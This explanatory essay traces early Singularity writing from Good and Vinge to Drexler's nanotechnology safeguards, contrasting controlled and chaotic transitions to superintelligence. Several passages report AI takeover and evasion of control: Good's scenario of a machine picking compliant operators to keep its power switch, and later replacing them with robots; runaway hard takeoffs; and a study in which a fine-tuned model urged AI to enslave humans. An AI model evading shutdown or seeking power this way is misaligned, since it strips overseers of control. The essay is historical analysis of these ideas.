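# Controlled and Chaotic Transitions to Superintelligence in Early Singularity Writing

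## What early Singularity writers meant by a controlled or chaotic transition

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology produces intelligence greater than human, and human affairs then change beyond recognition. A small number of mathematicians, engineers, philosophers and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the early 1960s and about 2001. Most of them thought that superhuman intelligence was possible and that people then living might see it, but they disagreed about how it would arrive. Some described a project that people could prepare for and steer. Others described a runaway process that might begin by accident, or worried that a war or a disaster involving another new technology would come before any superhuman mind existed.

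"Controlled transition" and "chaotic transition" are modern labels for that disagreement. In a controlled transition, people deliberately shape the start, the course or the result. A chaotic transition starts by accident, escapes human control, or involves war or technological disaster. The early writers mostly used other terms, which do not match these labels exactly.

### The word and the people who used it

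In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about accelerating technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) quoted this recollection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and added that von Neumann still appeared to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge used the word more narrowly, treating superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, accelerating progress would only produce technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

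Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) wrote science fiction and was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his website, lists a January 1983 opinion column for the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was partly complaining, as a novelist, that nobody could write a realistic interstellar future any more. He gave the argument at length in the 1993 paper, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In 1998 he explained that he had borrowed the term from mathematics and general relativity,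 where it marks a place where a smooth, simple model fails. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and he thought the name's greatest weakness was that it suggested this.

The central mechanism came from the British statistician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is based on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores and recalls meaning, but later writers quote a single paragraph near the start. In 1986, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler added a second technology to the discussion with *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about machines that build things molecule by molecule.

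Much of the later argument took place on the Extropians mailing list, an e-mail forum for people who hoped to overcome human biological limits through technology. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to test any one idea. In August 1998 he posted *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* to the list, announcing that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings. Thirteen responded, Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed on the list from 6 to 20 September (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Hanson invited Good and Drexler, but neither submitted written comments. The commenters included the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer still in his teens.

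In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to bring about the Singularity sooner. Around the same time, two better-known technologists reached a wider public. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* in 2000 urging researchers to give up some dangerous lines of work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published an essay on accelerating technological returns in 2001, around when the early period ends.

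### The basic terms

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. If engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence at all, he considered it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

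Yudkowsky's seed AI is a program that starts below human level and can redesign itself to become smarter. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he compared it to an acorn, which does not have to be a tree. Its builders don't have to write a mind as capable as their own, only a program just good enough at improving its own code to start the process.

Intelligence amplification, or IA, means raising human ability through interfaces, networks or biology instead of building a separate artificial mind. Vinge introduced the contrast with AI and thought IA was probably the easier road, since evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He guessed that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and he considered the Internet the fastest-moving IA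 project. Vinge also allowed for spontaneous emergence, in which a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind that nobody set out to build.

Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer. Vinge told the Extropians list that it had a special advantage because it avoids most people's reasons for thinking machine intelligence impossible. But an upload running on faster hardware would be only what he called weakly superhuman, a human-equivalent mind that thinks very quickly. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one in kind, not just in speed. To illustrate this, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight.

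Molecular nanotechnology is Drexler's proposal for manufacturing with machines that place atoms or molecules precisely. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his book, he contrasts it with "bulk technology", which handles atoms in huge numbers and includes everything from flint tools to silicon chips. Even a transistor in a microcircuit holds trillions of atoms. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* compares molecular nanotechnology to an automated factory full of conveyor belts, rollers and swinging robot arms. The key device is the assembler. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, an assembler would bond atoms or molecules by physical force and supply whatever energy the reaction needed, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes them in solution. Drexler expected assemblers to build copies of themselves, though not to make everything that could exist.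 Their ability to self-copy led to fears of nanowar, meaning large-scale war with weapons made this way, and of grey goo, a runaway mass of self-copying machines that consumes living matter.

Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that nanotechnology alone would not be a Singularity in Vinge's sense, and Vinge agreed. Vinge expected that without superhuman minds to handle the design work, the tools would become so complex that overall progress would level off.

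### Intention, speed and direction

The contrast between controlled and chaotic transitions conflates three questions: whether anyone intended the transition, how fast it happens, and whether anyone can direct the result. Knowing the answer to one helps very little in answering the others.

Of these routes to superintelligence, Good's machine is the most intentional. Engineers would set out to build it, and Good spent several paragraphs on what it would cost and who might pay. The least intentional is a network that wakes up without anyone planning it. IA falls in between. People intend each better interface and faster connection, but Vinge observed that most of the developers do not recognise their work as a step towards superhuman intelligence, so the transition as a whole would be unintended.

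When the transition starts and how long it takes are separate questions. Good guessed in one early essay that it would start in 1978, and by 1965 would say only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the century ended. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He and his critics disagreed most about how long the change would then take. In a message to the list, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson argued that most people would accept the changes Vinge described as possible over a billion years, and that the radical part was fitting them into a few years. In his 1993 talk, Vinge had gone further and wondered what the world would be like a month or two, or a day or two, after the first superhuman mind appeared.

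Vinge gave his own classification to the list on 16 September 1998, offering it "for planning purposes". It has three branches:

- no Singularity happens, or nobody can recognise it as one;
- a hard takeoff, a passage to superintelligence too quick for society to respond, taking hours to months;
- a soft takeoff, a passage spread over years or decades.

Vinge gave no durations; those are a later interpretation. He added that each kind of takeoff could come about through many mechanisms, and in the same message he bet on a very hard one. In his replies to the symposium, however, he wrote that a soft takeoff "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one", presumably because slow change leaves time to notice and correct mistakes. But the classification sorts futures by speed alone, so it groups a hard takeoff that a careful team had spent ten years preparing with one that began with a stray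 experiment.

His definition of the Singularity was even looser. By 1998 he had reduced it to the claims that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress harder to understand than any in the past. Neither claim was about speed or control. Hanson, who had hoped for a definite theory to criticise, gave up and told the list that "singularity" seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

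Whether people can steer the Singularity depends partly on how much they can predict about what follows it. Many of Vinge's readers treated the world after the Singularity as unknowable. Bostrom pointed out that if this were true even in principle, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of starting the Singularity to another, because nobody could say what difference it would make. Vinge did not hold this extreme view consistently. He thought people could not prevent the Singularity, but he also wrote that they had some freedom to set its initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might be hard to find.

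A fast transition can be planned. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then something better than a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Medicine and other pressing fields would then "make giant strides every month". Good eventually wanted a single such machine, under United Nations control, so that rival machines could not come into conflict.

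A slow transition can be chaotic. In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky described a first stage of the Singularity, the Horizon, when the first somewhat-better-than-human minds begin to complicate history. This stage might last a generation, during which progress speeds up, the social fabric tears, and the threat of nanowar makes nuclear annihilation look sane by comparison. The slowness is dangerous because it leaves the world exposed for longer.

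A transition can also be chaotic even when people build superintelligence deliberately. Vinge imagined two states with rival military programmes, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, and each taking greater risks as the other caught up. Neither government would have much control over what happened next, and Vinge thought this might be an extinction event.

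Four broad positions emerge from the early writing. The table sets them against the three questions.

| Position | Did anyone intend it? | How fast does it run? | Can anyone direct the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Perhaps not; it may surprise even the researchers involved | Probably a hard takeoff | Hardly; people may influence the initial conditions |
| Good, Drexler, Bostrom and Joy | Yes, or at least people can see it coming | Mostly fast once it begins | Yes, with preparation; for Joy, mainly by not building the dangerous technologies |
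| Yudkowsky | Yes, as a deliberate seed AI project | As fast as possible | In 1998 he trusted the machine's own reasoning; by 2001 he wanted builders to design for friendliness |
| More, Sandberg and Kurzweil | No single decision; it grows out of ordinary research and business | A soft takeoff, over years or decades | No one party; markets, institutions and the spread of technology shape it |

The writers in the second row disagree with each other the most. Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, while Joy wanted people to stop before they got that far. They share a row only because both thought that people's decisions beforehand would determine the outcome.

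## Vinge: superhuman intelligence that arises unplanned and cannot be stopped

Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence was coming within a generation and that no government could prevent it. He also suspected that its arrival would surprise even the people who produced it. He gave reasons for the inevitability that a reader can check one at a time, but he mostly described the surprise rather than arguing for it.

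### The 1993 argument

Vinge began with four possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, a computer network that becomes intelligent, interfaces that link people to computers so closely that the users would count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

He treated the number of routes as evidence for the Singularity, since only one of them has to work. Vinge (2010), in notes for a talk at an AI conference, still called this breadth one of the strongest arguments for it, and guessed that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were contributing. But the routes are not fully independent, because by his own account AI, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better computer hardware. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint of the essay with notes he added in 2003, extends this to biology, which needs better computers indirectly. A long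 stall in hardware would therefore set back all four routes.

The dates also rested on hardware trends. Computers had improved steadily for decades, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared that trend with an estimate of the brain's raw computing power. In his contribution to IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), Vinge recalled that Moravec, writing in 1988, expected hardware of roughly human power by 2010. Participants disagreed about such estimates at a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. A minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

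The majority's range runs from 2002 to 2032, and Vinge's own window, 2005 to 2030, falls just inside it. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so that machine minds would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, a deadline of 2030 for superhuman intelligence is optimistic, a difficulty Vinge didn't address. He kept to the window in 2003, 2008 and 2010, provided that no catastrophe intervened, and about four years of it remain.

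Vinge expected enormous change afterwards, by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which requires each variation to be tried out in a living creature. Humans can simulate "what if" cases in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A machine that ran such simulations much faster still would open a similar gap between itself and people, and could use that speed to create even more intelligent machines at shorter intervals.

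This is a good reason to expect faster progress on problems that thinking alone can solve. It is a weaker reason for problems that need an experiment, a clinical trial or a factory, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Vinge did not distinguish between the two kinds of problem in 1993. He also had only one precedent, the rise of humans among the other animals, which took far longer than the days or months he was contemplating.

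### Why a ban would only change who gets there first

Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbids the advance leaves that advantage to a competitor. He was thinking of stories such as Frank Herbert's *Dune*, where people have outlawed machines that imitate the human mind, and he did not believe such laws would hold in reality. He also doubted Drexler's plan to confine superhuman machines, because competitors would prefer less restricted versions.

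The argument is strongest where it describes how small steps could lead to a superhuman mind without anyone deciding to build one. A firm only has to want better scheduling software than its rival has, and an army only has to want a better targeting system. Each step is useful in itself, and it is not obvious which one is the last safe one.

Vinge's argument is weaker on agreements. He wrote as though each country would impose a ban alone, or would sign one and then cheat. But if rivals can check on each other, a country that stops does not have to fall behind, because the others have stopped too. This depends mainly on whether outsiders can detect the forbidden activity. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme, much as Vinge would have predicted. A weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. But the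 United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after their treaty of 1963, and those tests were easy to detect from far away.

In 1993, Vinge imagined superhuman intelligence growing out of ordinary research on interfaces, office software and computer networks. This supports his case against bans, because a government cannot forbid an experiment that nobody recognises as dangerous without forbidding most of computing. The largest AI systems of the 2020s are easier to regulate. Companies train them in huge data centres, using specialised chips from a few suppliers, and these are much harder to hide than a program on a workstation. The temptation to race remains, but an enforceable agreement is more plausible than Vinge allowed.

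Vinge thought competition made the Singularity certain, but he did not find that competition reassuring. In the 2003 notes, he called the arms race he described between two states the most nightmarish form of hard takeoff, because its last few hours might involve the equivalent of decades of ordinary espionage.

### Minds that nobody set out to build

Vinge described unplanned awakening in three settings, and they differ in how much is unplanned.

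The least surprising setting is the AI laboratory. In the 1993 essay, the researchers protest afterwards that all their earlier models were catatonic and that they "were just tweaking some parameters". They wanted to build an intelligent machine but had no idea that this adjustment would do it. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, added other variations, including a hard takeoff that follows from a random, innocent experiment and another that begins as a marketing coup, perhaps an accidental one. He suggested that a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and expected it to have no obvious precursors. As with an earthquake, planning for it might be impossible.

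In the second setting, manufacturers put small processors into cars, appliances and buildings and connect them, without anyone trying to build a mind. Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the networking spread widely enough, it might seem as if our artefacts as a whole had suddenly wakened. He gave this idea only one sentence then, but returned to it at greater length later. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, notes for a 2005 talk to systems programmers, he imagined every object carrying a record of what and where it is and exchanging messages with its neighbours, so that the physical world would serve as its own database. By 2008 he was calling this path Digital Gaia. He thought people would find it hard to deny because their everyday surroundings would become so strange, and he expected the resulting intelligence to be nothing like a human one. In 2010 he called it a "clearcut, credible path to the Singularity".

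The third setting is the Internet, with people as working parts of the mind. Vinge thought that the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity without the "group mind" of USENET, a worldwide discussion network whose users helped each other keep machines running. As connections, archives and processors improved, he saw the network becoming something like the biologist Lynn Margulis's view of the biosphere as a data processor, but a million times faster and with millions of intelligent humans among its components. In 2003 he wasn't sure whether it would be self-aware, and he wondered whether intelligence needs self-awareness only within a certain range of sizes.

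A drawback of the Internet version is that no observation could clearly refute it. Vinge admitted in 2008 that people might keep arguing about whether it had happened. In 1998 he told the Extropians list about an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought this kind of Singularity had taken place centuries ago.

### How the waking was supposed to work

Vinge suggested that a network could awaken as it gained more processors, faster links, larger archives and more users, but he said very little about how this would happen. He gave no threshold and did not explain why a network that carries messages for people should start to solve problems of its own.

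The Internet case has the best mechanism, because people solve harder problems when they can find each other and divide the work. But this is cooperation, and it doesn't require the Internet to wake up. In the laboratory case, Vinge implied that a design might be almost good enough, and that a small change might carry it over a threshold. Many physical systems behave like this, as water does at its freezing point, but Vinge cited no AI program that had done so.

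Vinge came closest to describing a mechanism for the embedded devices in a short 1996 essay, which he attached to his 1998 replies to critics. Bacteria pass genes between very different types, and he compared the whole bacterial kingdom to a library that holds some four billion years of solutions, where even the losers of a competition contribute to later solutions. Corporations work a little like this too, since a failed firm's knowledge often survives in other firms. Vinge used both comparisons to imagine a world of networked minds that merge and split as their tasks require.

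This is a suggestive account of life after the Singularity, but it doesn't explain how the network would become intelligent. Bacteria accumulate solutions because those with poor solutions leave fewer descendants. Thermostats and cars leave no descendants, and their programs undergo no selection unless an engineer arranges it. Once an engineer does, the process has an aim and someone responsible for it, so it is no longer spontaneous in the way that made the scenario frightening.

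Most of the rest is analogy. Vinge compared the approach of the Singularity to a shock wave forming in a gas, its start to an avalanche, and its importance to the rise of humankind. In 2010 he preferred the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. These comparisons convey what a sudden change might be like for those living through it, but they give no reason to expect one from computers. In 1993 he acknowledged that, for the days after the event, he had "only analogies to point to".

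Some of the most vivid details came from fiction. Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a 1983 story that he later expanded into a novel, is about a biologist who engineers his own white blood cells until colonies of them can think. When his employer orders him to destroy the cells, he injects them into his body, and they remake him and spread to other people. The story was Vinge's standard example of a change that takes hours or days. It fits his idea of an innocent experiment very well, although the intelligence arises from cells rather than a computer network.

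*The Tale of the Big Computer*, which the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published in 1966 under the name Olof Johannesson, describes a more gradual transition. People hand over more and more of the running of society to computers because the computers do it better. The story is as much about this dependence as about machines taking over. Vinge cited the book in 1993 among works showing that recognition of the coming "cataclysm" had spread. In his 2005 talk to programmers, though, he recommended it for a short, vivid episode in which the machines fail and civilisation crashes.

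In a later example, Hal Finney, a programmer and regular contributor to the Extropians list, recommended a worst-case story by Ed Merta to the list in December 2000. Finney described it as a frightening account of a destructive runaway AI. He quoted an imaginary news flash from 17 November 2039, which reports that American sea and space forces have bombarded scientific and industrial targets outside Pretoria and killed hundreds of human and robot workers.

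These stories show where the picture of a mind escaping from an unsuspecting laboratory came from, and why Vinge's readers already knew it before he argued for it. They are not evidence that events would go this way, because writers choose the speed and the disaster that make the plot work.

### The hope for intelligence amplification

If nobody can prevent superhuman intelligence, it matters which kind comes first. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be the safer kind, because people would take part in the change rather than just watch it. Some of his proposals were modest, such as a direct link into the brain that, at only 100 bits per second, could help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but would need a web of electrodes placed very precisely. Other proposals were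 more disturbing, such as growing animal embryos with access to simulated neural structures to see how their brains would develop.

By the end of the 1993 essay, Vinge had reasoned his way out of most of the hope. He was sure only that IA might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Humans also carry millions of years of evolution in which competition was often deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be far more benign than one built on "fang and talon". Sharing the benefits would not remove the problem either, since some people would regard an Internet that woke up along with all of humanity as a nightmare.

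Vinge still had the objection in mind in 2005, when he credited a version of it to his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis had said that if humans were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the worry but did not agree that Gannis should be the first.

He still saw two advantages in IA. Amplified researchers might keep up with events as the runaway approached, think about them, and perhaps exercise some control. The Internet could also bring in very many thoughtful people as advisers. Since nobody could ban secret military research on IA, he wanted governments to encourage public research and let as many people as possible benefit from it. By 2010 he had added that gradual amplification might be reasonably safe, but an abrupt jump would not be, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded".

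It is also unclear how long the human part of such a team would remain useful. Chess, where Vinge proposed human-computer teams, offers limited evidence. Garry Kasparov promoted such matches from 1998, and in open contests during the following decade good teams could beat strong computers playing alone. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little or nothing. If other work follows the same course, IA will give people influence only until their help stops improving the results. Vinge wrote in 2010 that the human side of a network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

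### The 1998 ranking

In September 1998 Vinge gave the Extropians list his order of likelihood, after remarking that it was really foolish to bet. Vinge's list ran as follows, from the most probable down:

1. a very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning great numbers of small connected devices;
2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
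3. IA, tied with Metaman, the writer Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its technology as one superorganism, which Vinge expected to bring a gentle takeoff.

He attached no probabilities. The list does not name a deliberate AI project, although in the same message he noted a high possibility that AI would lead to a hard takeoff. The route he favoured involved the least human intention, and he had explained how it would work in the least detail.

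The top two entries are nearly opposite futures, yet they depend on the same question, which is whether anyone learns to organise extremely complex software. Vinge put the pessimistic answer as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, *S*, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, *H*:

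*S* = *k* log *H*

Here *k* is a constant. Each doubling of *H* adds the same fixed amount to *S*. If hardware doubles every two years, software improves linearly while hardware grows exponentially, so the gain from each new generation of chips looks smaller and smaller relative to the added hardware. Vinge said that he was not claiming the law was true and that he had not defined "effectiveness". But by 2003 he considered the underlying worry the strongest argument against the Singularity, stronger than the philosophical objections to machine minds that he had discussed ten years earlier. In a 2007 talk, which the Long Now Foundation summarised in *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen*, he imagined such a failure, in which large automation projects fail, aircraft collide, hardware development falls behind, and strong AI never appears.

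Vinge also named signs to watch for, which is unusual in this literature. If programmers kept treating software as ordinary engineering, with every step specified, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful computers began to produce results by non-deterministic, biological methods, the Singularity was probably coming. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years, animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems.

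### What has emerged since

No computer network has woken up. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, the roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the idea that an artificial mind would come to life in a sudden "big bang", and expected machines to become more intelligent generation by generation. But he wondered whether something might already exist unnoticed on Google's servers, then probably the largest computer network in the world. At a conference in 2007, he asked Peter Norvig, a senior Google scientist, whether the company had seen any unexpected emergent properties. According to Brooks, Norvig said it had not.

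A blog report from September 2007, *Google co-evolving with Web*, gives a fuller answer to what may have been the same question. Norvig said that Google had thought it was simply indexing a copy of the Web, but website owners kept changing their pages after studying its rankings, and Google kept changing its methods in response. He also mentioned unexpected behaviour in how Google's computers balanced bandwidth between them. So large networks do things that their designers did not foresee. On the Web, the unforeseen behaviour came from people pursuing their own interests and did not resemble a mind.

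The Internet and the number of connected devices have grown enormously since then. Vinge thought such growth might be enough for the network to "wake up", but the systems that did become capable came from deliberate projects. Companies train large neural networks on vast amounts of text, much of it from the Internet, and then refine them by rewarding good answers.

His 1998 test has held up much better than his favourite scenario. Neural networks began to dominate image recognition in 2012, within the ten to fifteen years he had allowed. Engineers choose such a network's structure, its data and a measure of success, and a training process adjusts the numbers inside it, so nobody writes out its abilities step by step. In 2005 Vinge had listed "training/teaching" among the ways people might come to program, and had predicted software that would waste computing power on a huge scale without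 anyone being able to see exactly where. Both descriptions fit large neural networks, but he was wrong about their location. They are trained under central direction in large data centres, and the small devices in people's homes mostly just connect to the trained networks.

The evidence is mixed for the remaining case, researchers who were only adjusting parameters. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei, Yi Tay, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, such as arithmetic with a few digits, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This pattern looked rather like Vinge's threshold.

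Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the models. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and earns credit only when the whole answer is correct, its expected score is *p*⁵. As *p* climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, that score rises from about 3% to 59%, which can look like a sudden jump on a graph. When the researchers gave partial credit, the improvement became smooth. This weakens the claim that abilities appear suddenly more than the claim that they take people by surprise. Someone who knows that a curve is smooth may still not know which useful abilities will appear further along it, or when they will become good enough to matter.

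A similar exchange took place over reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model by rewarding correct final answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model began to write longer solutions and check its own steps, and its score on a demanding mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The developers presented the self-checking as something they had not directly taught. Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen, Wenjun Li and colleagues (2025) then examined the starting model in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and found that it sometimes checked itself before any reward training. They also traced part of the growth in length to a bias in the training formula, which favoured longer wrong answers. The gain in mathematics was real, but the self-checking had a visible precursor, whereas Vinge's hard takeoff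 was supposed to happen without one.

The closest match to Vinge's surprised researchers involves a change in a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or politics. Afterwards the model sometimes told users that AI should enslave humans, or offered malicious advice, and it gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers had not intended this small, narrow adjustment to change the model's behaviour across many unrelated subjects. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The training made the model less trustworthy but no more intelligent,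 so the result supports Vinge's suspicion that builders can be surprised by what they build, but not his idea that a superhuman mind might appear in the same way.

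## Good, Drexler, Bostrom and Joy: preparing for the transition or holding it back

The argument that people can shape the transition depends on their acting before a superhuman mind or a self-copying machine exists, while they still decide who builds it, what safeguards it has and what else is ready when it arrives. Afterwards they may decide very little. Good, Drexler, Bostrom and Joy all accepted this, but they wanted to use the time beforehand in very different ways.

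### Good's condition

The journalist James Barrat, in a book extract on Gizmodo, noted that later writers usually quote Good's line about the last invention but drop its condition, that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. Good was unsure whether the machine would be a benefit at all, but without the condition he seems to promise that it will meet every need. He took a published estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that the value could turn out to be negative, because the human race might become redundant.

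Good's condition requires less than full control, so people wouldn't already need a controlled machine to learn how to control one. The machine only has to answer some questions honestly while it is still too weak for a bad answer to be fatal, and its builders can use the answers to make the next machine safer. Good did not discuss how the builders would check the machine's advice. Someone who doesn't know how to control an ultraintelligent machine can't easily tell a sound method from one that leaves the machine free.

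Good's 1965 paper also didn't explain how to make a machine docile. He expected instructors to train it like a child, with positive and negative reinforcement, but he proposed this to make it competent. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes him as saying in 1959 that the important thing was to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he answered the claim that a machine without feelings could have no motives by pointing out that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. He was also optimistic about rivalry. If America and Russia each built a machine, he expected the two to meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

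By 1970 Good was more wary. Some people had suggested that humans keep control of the power switch. In a passage Muehlhauser reproduces, Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study safeguards and hoped they would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. In 1982 he observed that philosophers had not settled ethics in 2,500 years, and suggested that people might have to build the machine first and then ask it for the answers. So Good had a clear idea of what goals a safe machine would have, but no method for building one or testing whether it was safe.

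Good later suspected that his paper should have opened by linking the machine to human extinction rather than survival, according to a 1998 autobiographical note described in Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013). He thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover.

### Drexler's programme

Drexler worked out methods in much more detail, though mostly for nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he assumed that some "leading force", probably controlled by one or more governments, would build assemblers first, and he asked what it should do if its leaders were trying to act wisely. Their main problem would be that a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. Building the defence would also require assemblers, so even a careful leader would face a period when dangerous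 replicators were possible and the defence wasn't ready.

Engineers could shorten this dangerous period through what Drexler called design-ahead, designing machines from known physics before anyone has the tools to make them. Having designs ready would help with a sudden breakthrough, since self-copying assemblers could become abundant within days. But a hostile state can also design weapons ahead, and it has the easier task. Drexler did not think design-ahead could eliminate the dangerous period.

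To prevent accidents, Drexler wanted early replicators to be unable to survive in the wild. Engineers could give them counters that stop them after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on artificial "vitamins" that exist only in a laboratory. Engineers could also keep the replicators from evolving by giving each one several copies of its instructions, which it would compare to correct errors.

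He illustrated the power of such redundancy with a bridge that needs five cables. Each cable breaks about once a year and takes a day to repair. If the bridge has six cables, one of them breaks about six times a year, and each time there is roughly a 5 in 365 chance that another breaks before the repair is finished. The bridge falls about once in twelve years. If it has ten cables, five others must break during the same repair, which happens at a rate of about

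10 × 126 / 365⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year,

where 126 is the number of ways to choose five cables from the other nine. That is once in about five billion years, and Drexler's own figure, "over ten million years", was very cautious. The calculation assumes that the cables fail independently, however. If they share a design error, they may all fail together, and extra copies are no help. Drexler's remedy was to use several independent designs and to test them patiently.

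Drexler worried more about theft and rivalry than about accidents. He proposed distributing limited assemblers, which could make houses, computers or toothbrushes but not weapons or unrestricted copies of themselves. If people could get almost anything they wanted from safe machines, fewer would have a reason to steal or reinvent the dangerous kind. This would remove the economic motive but do little to stop a government or group that wants the weapons.

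Drexler designed the sealed assembler laboratory for scientists and engineers, who would still need assemblers they could program freely. The device is the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors, a demolition charge and a thick shell of diamond composite surround the space, and any attempt to break in burns the contents. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* compares a one-centimetre wall around a device a thousandth of a millimetre wide to a wall kilometres thick around a person.

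Drexler's sealed assembler labs keep matter in but let information out, which is their weak point. He wanted people to be able to build even "voracious replicators" inside in complete safety. Someone who perfected one would leave with a tested design and need only one unrestricted assembler elsewhere to make it. Drexler relied on a public review before limited assemblers could make any new design outside. This review would catch an honest hobbyist's mistake but would not stop a state with its own assemblers. He also suggested destroying the records of how the first assemblers were made, though he admitted this would only cause delay.

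For lasting protection, Drexler proposed the active shield, a population of nanomachines that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Engineers and hobbyists would develop shields in sealed laboratories by pitting them against invented threats, and later test them in space. As evidence that this could work, Drexler noted that cells and bodies still defend themselves after a billion years of attack by viruses and bacteria. He acknowledged that these biological defences had often failed. An animal species can survive an epidemic that kills most of its members, but Drexler's shield would have to stop every replicator able to destroy the biosphere.

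Drexler thought the leading force could achieve this with automated engineers that worked a million times faster than people. His plan for controlling nanotechnology therefore depends on extremely capable AI that its owners can trust. He expected AI systems made of many diverse parts that check one another to be trustworthy, but he gave this much less attention than he gave the assemblers.

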